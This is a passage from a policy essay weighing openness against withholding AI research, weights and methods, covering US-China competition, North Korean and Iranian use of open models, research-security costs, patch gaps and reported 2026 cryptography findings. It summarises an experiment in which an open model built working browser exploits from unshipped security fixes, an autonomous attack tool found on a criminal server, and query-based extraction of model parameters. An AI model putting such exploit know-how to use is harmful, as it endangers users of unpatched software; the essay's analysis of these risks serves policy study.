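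Commey's model allows for delays between release and use, so it can also be applied to papers. If an actor needs *ℓ* years to turn a paper into something usable, publication increases its discounted access by e^(−(*λ* + *ρ*)*ℓ*)/(*λ* + *ρ*). Suppose a strong rival needs three months, about as long as Ho estimated for training a model with a newly copied method, and defenders need a year. At Commey's baseline rates, withholding the paper reduces discounted access by 0.56 for the rival and 0.33 for the defenders, whereas withholding weights reduced it more for the defenders than for the rival.

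So the argument that restriction mostly hurts defenders is much weaker for papers, at least for defenders who can't train models themselves. They may still lose indirectly, because other people turn published methods into security tools and open models. The rival would also lose less than this if it found the method sooner than its baseline rate implies, as a good Chinese laboratory well might.

### Major states and small groups

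A restriction that barely affects a major state may still hold back a small group. Suppose a state can get a substitute by waiting for another company to publish one (at a rate of 0.4 a year), by distillation (0.35) or by developing its own (0.2). These rates add up to 0.95 a year, so the state would wait about 13 months on average. A criminal gang that can only wait for another company to publish would wait an average of 30 months. If every other company also stopped publishing, the state's average wait would rise to 22 months and the gang would never get a substitute.

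Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* also notes that China may already have powerful closed models, whereas smaller states and non-state groups may rely more on open ones. CSET agrees that open models help people who lack the resources to train their own, but considers it unclear how much.

Many small groups can't run a large open model themselves. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. But they can rent an open model from a hosting company, sometimes very cheaply. Commey cites AISI's estimate that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures cover only use of the model, and a real attack also requires skilled people and a way into the target.

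The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that a single release of open weights reaches every type of actor at once, so a developer cannot publish weights for hospitals and keep them from criminals. It suggests that developers may therefore need to withhold open weights at a lower level of capability than they would a hosted model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that developers profile likely attackers before a release, because existing databases mostly record what attackers have already done. Profiling would at least make a developer state whether it is trying to delay a government such as China's or a group of extortionists.

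### Iran and North Korea

Some states, such as Iran and North Korea, fit neither description. Their governments will break laws to get technology, as a major rival's would, but they have far fewer chips and researchers than China. If the Goldilocks zone exists, they are good candidates for it.

North Korea publishes very little AI research. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 161 North Korean papers possibly involving AI from 2017 to 2023, which ranked the country 145th in the world. China had about 860,000. The count leaves out North Korean journals, so it may miss much domestic work. About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, even though the UN Security Council had banned scientific cooperation with North Korea in 2016.

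That ban may still have had some effect. The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025) reports that Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, described sanctions as a major barrier to exchanging technology. Kim also said North Korea was sending students and researchers to Russia and elsewhere.

The most detailed evidence comes from the security company Genians, which examined the logs of servers used by Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group. Kimsuky had installed three free programs for running open models on its own computers and had set one up to search its own documents. It had also saved Korean blog posts explaining how to use such models. Genians found no large training datasets or altered models in the logs, and so no sign that the group was training models. Kimsuky was learning to use other people's work, and had enough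 skill to do so. It also asked ChatGPT questions, so it wasn't relying entirely on open models.

According to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), North Korea often reuses open-source projects with few changes instead of developing its own. It can also get unpublished technology through its IT workers, who hide their identities to get jobs abroad. Some of them take these jobs to steal their employers' technology. An investigator watched one worker use a language model to answer technical questions in an interview with an AI organisation. The same day, about 20 other companies showed interest in hiring the worker for AI jobs.

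In March 2025, Iran unveiled a national AI platform built on open-source software. Vice-President Hossein Afshin said at the time that sanctions would make no difference because Iran already had the technology, Iran International reports. Leeron Walter of the data protection company Teramind told Fortune (2026) that Iran can run Meta's Llama or DeepSeek's models offline, and that this is safer for Iran than misusing an American service that monitors its customers.

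Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* concludes that AI made Iranian hackers faster at things they already did, such as writing malicious code and deceptive emails, but gave them no fundamentally new abilities. In one campaign against Iranian activists, investigators found many traces of AI-written code but concluded that it had not made up for the attackers' poor technical understanding. Iranian groups also used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, despite sanctions that make American models harder for them to get. This suggests that lack of skill often limited them more than lack of access, though Iran's long internet blackouts hide a lot of what happened.

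Both countries also get help from stronger ones, which Shevlane and Dafoe classify as sharing between potential attackers. Recorded Future cites reports that Russia supplied Iran with drone parts and tactical advice during the 2026 war, and it traces much of Iran's surveillance equipment to China. Russia or China may therefore still supply Iran with a capability that American rules keep from it.

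Iran and North Korea would probably lose more than China if everyone stopped publishing model weights, since they depend on models they would struggle to train themselves. But an American restriction would still leave them Chinese models. Tools like those on Kimsuky's servers can also run small models on an ordinary PC. Even China's draft export controls, if officials applied them to downloads, would mostly affect models much larger than these.

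## When is openness the stronger policy?

When an American laboratory publishes a method, its rivals in China can use it, but so can every other American laboratory and researchers abroad who may improve it. A government that restricts access to research may delay those rivals, but it also gives up any benefits it was getting from openness.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short run, because it lets more people use existing techniques at almost no extra cost. Companies also have their own reason to publish, since many good researchers won't work where they can't publish. Bostrom was much less sure about the long run. If laboratories share their code and science, the leading ones may be close together when somebody is about to build very advanced AI. A developer with a two-year lead can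 stop for six months to fix a safety problem, while one with a three-month lead would be overtaken. He thought openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long run.

Bostrom asked what would be best for the world. For a government that mainly wants to stay ahead, a benefit its rival shares equally has little value.

### Faster work at home

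American inventors depend heavily on foreign science. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026) traces chains of citations from 360,419 papers funded by the US National Science Foundation to the nearest patents that built on them. Americans wrote 83 percent of the papers at the start of these chains and produced 62 percent of the patents at the end, but foreigners wrote 56 percent of the papers in between.

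Esposito then simulated barriers by randomly deleting citations that crossed the US border and rerouting each chain along the next shortest path to a patent. Deleting half of these citations reduced the number of chains ending in American patents by 11 percent and the number ending in foreign patents by 7 percent. Deleting all of them reduced those numbers by 16 and 64 percent. The number of completed chains per American paper also fell by half, and by slightly more in AI.

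Most of that halving occurs because Americans now write about 55 percent of the intermediate papers on chains that end in American patents, and in complete isolation they would have to write all of them. That alone would cut the number of chains per paper by about 45 percent.

The simulation probably overstates the harm because nobody in it rediscovers a lost result. It also cuts the flow of knowledge in both directions, as the First World War did, so it doesn't describe a country that stops publishing but keeps reading other countries' research. When Esposito deleted only 10 percent of the citations, slightly more chains ended in American patents than before, which gives some support to light restrictions.

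Closing research also costs money. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, estimated that secure buildings and compliance staff might add $1 million to $3 million a year to a research programme that already costs about that much (cited in Donovan, 2026, *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists). The estimate is based on one university's expenses, so others might pay much more or less.

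### Errors that outsiders found

Donovan, who used to work on research security at the White House, retells a story by the physicist Richard Feynman about the Manhattan Project. Staff at Oak Ridge were separating uranium without knowing enough nuclear physics to solve their own problems, because secrecy rules kept that knowledge at Los Alamos. This also put the plant at risk of a major accident. Production recovered only after Feynman and others persuaded the government to share the knowledge.

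In 2020 OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data, and the rule strongly favoured size. Two years later DeepMind showed that this was wasteful. Its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same compute, because DeepMind had trained it on more than four times as much text. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a graph in the Chinchilla paper and found that one of the paper's three estimates of the best division was also wrong.

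OpenAI might eventually have found its own mistake, but only after using more compute on models that were too large. But the correction was just as useful to Chinese laboratories, so it made American research more efficient without necessarily adding to the American lead.

### Researchers from abroad

Openness also helps America attract people. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that students from China earned 17 percent of all American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and that about 87 percent of such graduates have stayed in the country. If America seems hostile to them, it may lose both the students and the graduates who would have stayed to work.

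The best test so far is the China Initiative, which the US Department of Justice ran from 2018 to early 2022 to stop economic espionage. In practice it mostly pursued academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. It publicly investigated about 150 academics and charged some two dozen. Gang Chen, an MIT professor, lost his laboratory after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

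Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, though many of them may never leave. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them. The respondents were volunteers, and frightened people may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures are probably lower.

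Some Chinese scientists did leave America. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a return to China in 2019 and later became dean of Peking University's AI institute. By 2018 the number of junior scientists returning each year was four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and by 2021 it had reached five to six times that level in most fields. The rise began well before the China Initiative, so the initiative can explain only part of it. Those who returned were a very small share of the Chinese scientists in America.

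Chinese graduates also became 16 percent less likely to attend an American PhD programme between 2016 and 2019, according to a working paper by Robert Flynn and colleagues reported in Fortune (2024).

Donovan's most worrying case dates from the 1950s, when the US detained and then deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on suspicion of communist sympathies. Qian went on to build China's missile and space programmes. Donovan sees the same flaw in today's grant rules. When an agency turns down a researcher because of foreign ties, the researcher still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere, perhaps from the government that worried the agency.

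Researchers can also leave for reasons other than restrictions. In July 2026 the Nobel laureate Omar Yaghi announced that he was moving from Berkeley to Tsinghua to lead an institute that combines AI and chemistry. Frankel's *Squandering an Inheritance* connects the move with US research funding cuts, which Yaghi had criticised.

### What the investigations cost American science

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021, 214 cases were publicly known, 90 percent of them involving China.

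*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts et al., 2024) measured how this affected the life sciences. It compared 35,140 American scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had worked only with other foreigners. After 2018, the first group's output fell by about 2 percent relative to the second group's, and citations of its papers fell by about 10 percent. The drop began in 2019, before the pandemic. The first group had well over a hundred scientists for each known case, so most of the damage must have come from caution and lost partners. Scientists interviewed for the study said much the same, and several had changed their research topics to avoid working with China.

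It isn't clear whether the papers got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite them. In the fields where American scientists with Chinese partners suffered most, output grew more slowly in both America and China, and the association was steeper for China.

A second study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covered all of science and engineering. It matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign partners were from other countries. From 2019 the first group received 17.5 percent less federal money a year. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the second group. Many in the first group who kept publishing moved to new topics, which reduced the loss of funding except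 in sensitive fields such as electronics and nanotechnology.

These studies measure the harm done by discouraging contact. Nobody in them lost access to a published paper, and withholding papers might do more or less harm. The studies also mostly cover university science, while much of the important work in AI happens in companies that take no federal grants.

### Seeing what the rival is doing

Scientists who work with Chinese colleagues also learn what those colleagues are attempting before they publish it. Donovan argues that spies are a poor substitute, because few intelligence officers have enough scientific training to pass unnoticed in a university laboratory. American security rules discourage contact with seven universities with close military ties, which are among China's best.

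Contact between American and Chinese researchers is shrinking. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner, 2025) reports that joint American and Chinese papers fell nearly 20 percent, from about 55,000 in 2017 to 45,000 in 2022. Over a slightly longer period, American papers with European Union co-authors rose by 21 percent and those with Indian co-authors nearly doubled. Joint American and Chinese work on advanced uses of neural networks fell by 54 percent over a decade.

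Simon and Wagner attribute the pattern to deliberate decoupling in sensitive fields. That is probably right for AI, but joint papers on water treatment and urban transport, which few governments would consider military subjects, also fell by about 46 percent. Some Chinese researchers have also been choosing to avoid American partners.

This may not matter much for AI. Americans can still read what Chinese laboratories publish, and Flynn and colleagues found no drop in American citations of Chinese research. Americans lose only what goes unpublished, such as failed experiments and plans for the next project. The loss would be more serious if Beijing's draft export rules led Chinese laboratories to publish less.

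### Wide use

A developer gets free help when many people use its work. In March 2023, soon after Meta's first Llama model leaked, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the model on a laptop. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, because suppliers had adopted them as a standard.

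Countries may benefit in a similar way, though the evidence is thinner. The Quincy Institute warns in another brief that if China becomes the centre of international research, America will lose influence and know less about new technology. Chinese models account for a large share of downloads, which suggests that this shift has begun for open-weight models. But wide use of a country's technology gives it less power than one might expect. DeepSeek has said that it trains its models with PyTorch, a free software library that Meta created, and the US government could not now stop it from using PyTorch.

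### Methods that came back

The clearest gain for the US is that it can use what Chinese laboratories publish. In February 2024 DeepSeek described a cheaper form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The usual approach trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how good an answer was likely to be. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer *i* earns a reward *rᵢ*, its score is

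*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model therefore learns most from rare successes, and the laboratory saves the cost of a second network.

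fafi25, in *The Foundation Nobody Owns*, a newsletter essay, calls GRPO a default across the field. That is hard to check for OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't publish their training methods, but others have been open about it. The French company Mistral used a modified GRPO for its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June 2025. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 on GRPO and added improvements from ByteDance and Tsinghua.

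DeepSeek also found a way to compress the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, which takes up a lot of a chip's memory. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, uses this technique and has nearly the same overall design as DeepSeek's V3.

Some methods have passed between American and Chinese developers more than once. Late in 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan published Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, which he and others had tried only on fairly small models. The Chinese company Moonshot adapted it to larger ones, and reported in February 2025 that Muon needed only about half the compute of the standard rule. Moonshot published the details, and American startups such as Essential AI have since trained models with Muon. If Jordan had kept Muon secret, Moonshot would have gone without a valuable method, and American laboratories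 would have had to do Moonshot's work themselves.

The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's releases had intensified competition in the US and pushed American companies towards more efficient methods and greater openness. That openness has not lasted at the leading companies, which currently benefit from reading Chinese papers while publishing little about their own methods.

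### The case for closing

Experts still disagree about whether openness is worth the risk, as they did in Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* in November 2026. One side points out that a leader has more to give away. If America pays for a hundred failed experiments and publishes the one that worked, China gets the result and can use its own chips for something else. America benefits from Chinese papers in the same way, but a country that is ahead has less to learn from them.

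Another difficulty with openness is reciprocity. At a National Academies event, Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer, said scientific cooperation should depend on transparency and equal treatment, since China always acts in its own interests. She doesn't want to end all cooperation, but she rejects the claim that America needs China's help with problems such as climate change.

Joint work can also end up serving the Chinese military. The House committee's count of Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors included many whose co-authors worked at institutions tied to defence research. An American professor usually can't tell what a co-author's university will do with a method for tracking moving objects, and the university may have no choice about sharing it with the military.

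The strongest evidence for restriction comes from the China Initiative's effect on researchers in China. In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans but never with Europeans to those who had worked with Europeans but never with Americans. The first group's citations fell by 6 percent and its papers in top journals by about 9 percent. The best researchers in US-led fields lost the most. Their new co-authors were also weaker than the Americans they replaced.

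The damage per researcher was about as large as Jia and colleagues found in America, but more researchers in China were exposed to it. In 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers had American co-authors, while 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones. About half of China's papers in top journals involved someone who held or had held an American post, while a third of America's involved someone with a present or past Chinese post. An American government that cared only about its position relative to China could therefore call the China Initiative a success.

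Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that Chinese researchers would have published 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000, if cooperation had continued. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reports that China's total output grew from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, or 12 percent a year. At that pace, the missing papers equal about 20 months of growth. The true delay is probably shorter, since China's best work seems to have grown faster than the rest. But even a one-year delay would be longer than most estimates of China's lag in AI.

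However, this was a single setback, and Aghion and colleagues found that China's upward trend continued. Paper counts are also a poor guide to when a particular capability arrives. Most of the lost papers were unrelated to AI, and Chinese AI laboratories grew much stronger over the same years.

The restrictions may have missed their target as well. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, takes the fall in joint research since 2019 as a sign that protective policies are working. But Wagner found that the share of Chinese papers with co-authors from any foreign country fell by only three to six percentage points in fields with military uses, such as computer science and engineering, and by eight to 24 points in fields such as nursing, dentistry and psychology. If the policies had scared people away from sensitive work, the fields with military uses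 should have seen the larger drop.

Both can be right, because Chinese computer scientists who lost American partners may have found others in Europe or Asia. Wagner doesn't claim to have measured the effect of any policy, and the shares fell partly because purely Chinese research grew so fast. She also found that Chinese computer science papers used fewer security-related words after 2018, while papers worldwide used more. If researchers are describing the same work in safer words, officials who screen papers by keyword will miss more of it.

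Distrust of China extends well beyond military subjects. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* describes an experiment in which 1,249 American policymakers and foreign policy experts judged a proposed research project. Sixty-eight percent supported it without conditions when the partners were German, compared with 28 percent when they were Chinese. The gap appeared even in environmental science.

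### Guarding companies more than universities

Donovan accepts that America has secrets worth keeping, but thinks the government is protecting them in the wrong place. Companies produce most of the patented and sensitive technology, while the current rules focus on university staff and their foreign ties. He thinks the government should judge the technology more than the person's contacts, and let groups of companies protect their knowledge together, with incentives such as better contract terms or less paperwork.

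Donovan would also make more use of classification. Agencies such as the National Science Foundation have no officials who can classify research at the secret level, so they depend on other agencies to review it, and he has heard that such reviews almost never happen. Under his approach, a result would be either secret, with a clear law against leaking it, or open to everyone. He considers it incoherent to want research that anyone can read except the Chinese government.

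This fits AI well, since the leading companies have the methods that China most lacks. But classification could be too broad. A classified training method would be off limits to most American startups, and probably to many of the foreign citizens who work at the companies that invented it.

The Quincy Institute proposes a more flexible scheme that sorts joint research into green, yellow and red levels of risk. Scientists would do much of the sorting. Donovan wants government officials to decide instead, because he thinks universities have an incentive to choose the least restrictive rules.

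### Conditions

Openness is most useful when the open country gains more from it than its rival does. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival, and each would make one unit of progress a month if research stayed open. The leading country then imposes restrictions that slow both countries for two years.

| Leader slowed by | Rival slowed by | Gap after two years | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's level |
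|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 7.2 units | 8.0 months |
| 5% | 5% | 6.0 units | 6.3 months |
| 5% | 0% | 4.8 units | 4.8 months |
| 10% | 5% | 4.8 units | 5.1 months |

In the first row, the leader gains two months of lead and gives up 1.2 months of its own progress, which a government might accept. In the last two rows, the leader gives up progress and ends up with a smaller lead. Aghion's results suggest that the China Initiative was closer to the first row for science in general. Restricting AI methods may be closer to the last row, because Chinese laboratories now publish so many of them and an American company with far more compute can often use a shared idea sooner.

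The third row covers the case where the rival could get the result anyway. If an American laboratory had invented something like GRPO in 2023, it might have gained from keeping the method secret for a few months. Once DeepSeek had published its version, secrecy would no longer have kept anything important from China, though it might still have kept American improvements on the method from other Americans.

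Openness is also more valuable when many scattered people need the research to protect themselves and, as in Commey's baseline, would take longer than the adversary to find a substitute. Whether to publish a better way to find software flaws is a hard decision, because attackers can use it too. The decision is much easier for a better test of whether a model is hiding its abilities, or a way to stop a model from following a criminal's instructions, because America would lose little if Chinese laboratories used either one.

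## When can withholding work?

People who favour restriction can concede to sceptics that ideas spread, rivals are clever, and few secrets last, because a secret only has to last until defenders have acted on it or the leader has used its lead. Withholding also keeps a choice open, since a laboratory can publish a result later but cannot make it secret again once it is out. This matters most when nobody yet knows how dangerous the result is.

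On this view, withholding is likely to cause a useful delay under five conditions:

1. Only a few groups have the knowledge.
2. None of them has published it.
3. Outsiders can't easily infer it from a product or from what its owners do.
4. The rival is short of something else it needs, such as chips.
5. A short delay is enough.

Open AI research fails the second condition by definition and usually the first as well, so the best cases for withholding lie elsewhere.

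### What AI companies stopped publishing

For about two decades, companies published more and more AI research. In 2023, Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* that the share of papers at the leading AI conferences with an author from industry rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020.

The leading companies then began withholding more of their research. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jeff Dean told Google's AI researchers that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to The Washington Post. In March, OpenAI published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

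In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers also had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, because a company can publish as many papers as before while withholding the few that would help a competitor most.

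A broader measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities use to score AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The real decline may be smaller, because the researchers changed some questions and companies between the two years. Many questions also concern data and use, which reveal little about methods. Still, the decline is consistent with the sharp drop in companies' share of the most-cited AI papers after 2022.

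A six-month embargo could put a rival at a large disadvantage. If better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival that learned every method six months late would need about 2.4 times as much compute to keep up. DeepMind's embargo alone would do far less, since most methods come from elsewhere.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay contains the best-known argument for protecting such methods above almost anything else. He argued that knowing the methods gave nobody much of an advantage while companies published nearly everything, but that this was changing. Language models were running out of text to learn from, so researchers would have to invent new ways of training them, and this time the companies would keep the inventions secret. He thought a few years of such secrets might be worth as much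 as a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He also argued that the methods needed protection sooner than model weights did, because the most dangerous weights did not exist yet, while the methods were already circulating in poorly secured offices.

The size of his estimate is plausible. At the same sixfold yearly gain, methods alone would give a 100-fold advantage after about two and a half years, provided the rival discovered nothing itself.

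Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would make the key discoveries within one or two years and promptly leak them to China. Two and a half years later, Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones, but the best-documented case doesn't fit his explanation. The most important new method of that period was probably training reasoning models, and one of OpenAI's research leaders credited DeepSeek with finding some of the core ideas independently. Spies may have taken other methods without leaving a public trace, so this case is weak evidence against his explanation.

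One objection to his plan is that staff change employers. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that 67 percent of OpenAI's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic. Most who leave join other American companies, but Yao Shunyu left OpenAI in 2025 and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind paid some departing staff in Britain not to work for a competitor for up to a year. This delays the spread of what they know, but California law makes the practice hard to copy there.

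Outsiders can also reconstruct some of what a company hides. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on ordinary queries to two small OpenAI models and recovered each model's entire final layer and exact width. OpenAI and Google then made the technique harder to use. But outsiders can learn almost nothing from a model's width about how its developer trained it, which is the kind of secret Aschenbrenner cared about.

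Even a correct leak of a model's design may not be enough for an adversary to match the model. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it described as the model's architecture. OpenAI never confirmed the details. If they were correct, Chinese laboratories had the design for ten months before any of them matched GPT-4, presumably because they lacked chips, data or practice.

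Unpublished methods therefore meet the first two conditions well. They only partly meet the condition about inference, because a rival can see that something works but often not how. China's chip shortage makes each method more valuable to withhold. Whether a short delay is enough depends on what the lead is for.

None of this supports closing research that is already open. A company can keep its own work secret without a new law and has to control only its own employees, but a government closing university research would have to control thousands of groups, many of them abroad.

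### Fixes that have not reached users

A delay of a few days can be enough when defenders have already done most of the work. Developers of open-source software often put a repair into the public code before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, anyone can compare the old code with the new to look for the flaw.

In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry tested for Epoch AI whether an AI model could turn public security fixes into attacks before the fixes reached users (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). They gave Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 access to public changes in the Firefox browser's code. The model used repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six recent releases, each for about $1,000 of compute. A victim would only have had to load a web page.

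Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to develop, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian report on the study. Each also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time, so keeping it secret would have protected nobody. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after a warning from Epoch AI. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, so the result doesn't hold for all software, though a stronger model might succeed.

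Suppose a repair is public for ten days before the update arrives, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit from it. Users are then exposed for eight days. If the developers keep the repair private for the first eight days, an attacker who relies on it cannot have an exploit ready before the update arrives. If users install the update at once, eight days of secrecy are enough to protect them from this attacker.

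Withholding is harder for projects that do all their work in public, and withholding only the explanation of a repair achieves less than it used to. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes its usual practice of keeping detailed bug reports private for several months after a repair, to protect people who update slowly. An AI system can now work out much of what such a report would explain. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that in November Google found such a system on a criminal's server. It ran day and night, comparing website software before and after repairs and attacking sites that hadn't updated, without a person approving each attack.

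Attackers sometimes don't need to see a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public patch existed. If that is typical, open-source developers can no longer rely on their usual practice of quietly preparing a patch while word spreads that something is wrong. They would have to tell fewer people or finish the patch sooner.

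As with model weights, such an embargo would hold back criminals more than a major state, which may have its own stock of flaws that no one else has found.

### The weaknesses in encryption

The cryptographic findings of 2026 are the most serious current test of withholding, because a rival state would want them badly and American companies seem to have kept them secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. Private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

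The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave AI cryptography research to small, tightly defined teams that would coordinate with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

How far the companies complied is unclear. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, summarises a Reuters report of 6 December that all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei, writing the same day, was not sure that all of them had. The news agency AFP, in the Khaleej Times article, took the companies' public statement to mean that they were still running tests. The companies may be checking what new models can do without developing the attacks further, which would fit all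 three accounts.

In that statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings inside the companies and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Without those safeguards, a customer with the right model might find the same weaknesses by asking it.

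The companies could not hide everything, because people had to know enough to protect themselves. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the difficulty as warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and that they don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. A foreign codebreaker now knows that there is something to find and which systems to ignore. The defenders' preparations may also give attackers clues. Attackers will have noticed Google and Mozilla's announcement on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used standard (thezvi, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*), though the move may be only a precaution.

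Few groups have models that can do this work, but after two separate discoveries, a third group with an equally good model might not need long. Private tests have found that open models lag by eight to ten months. If the American models were good enough by July 2026 and Chinese models follow with the same lag, a Chinese laboratory could make the same discoveries between March and May 2027. A chip shortage could delay that, and theft, which VandeHei says intelligence officials fear, could bring it forward.

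Defenders have very different deadlines for changing their encryption. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 and hopes to finish most critical systems by the end of March. Anthropic and OpenAI are on a similar schedule. The official American and British target is the start of 2031. Secrecy might just last long enough for the fastest companies, but it is very unlikely to last until the official deadline.

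Changing the encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If a message sent today has to stay secret for ten years, the methods for breaking its encryption have to stay out of the rival's hands until 2036, even if the sender changes the encryption in 2027. Digital signatures, which prove who sent something, are easier to protect because a forged signature is mostly useful while other people's computers still accept the old system. A short delay may therefore be enough to prevent forgery but not to keep old messages secret.

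### Withholding a result or stopping the research

The NSA's request went further than keeping results secret, because it would also slow the research, which Goldwasser opposes. Goldwasser attributes much of modern cryptography's strength to decades of open attempts to break it. (Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.)

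The disagreement depends largely on how a rival would get the knowledge. A pause leaves less for a rival to steal, but it doesn't delay one that would make the discovery itself. In that case, the US may learn of the next weakness later than China does. Rediscovery is a real possibility, but so is theft, since the companies mostly supervise their own security. The NSA's proposal of small, closely watched teams is a reasonable compromise if those teams can still search for weaknesses quickly.

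The agency is considering stricter rules. According to Faisal's account of the Reuters report, people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work might need security clearances, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Ordinary customers would be less able to use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be more likely to succeed than the NSA's attempt to restrain academics in the 1970s because they would apply to a much smaller group, but they would not bind a laboratory in Beijing.

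VandeHei adds that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, more than the public knew. The June order against Anthropic showed that a model kept on its developer's servers is easier to withhold than a mathematical idea.

### Publish, delay, share or keep

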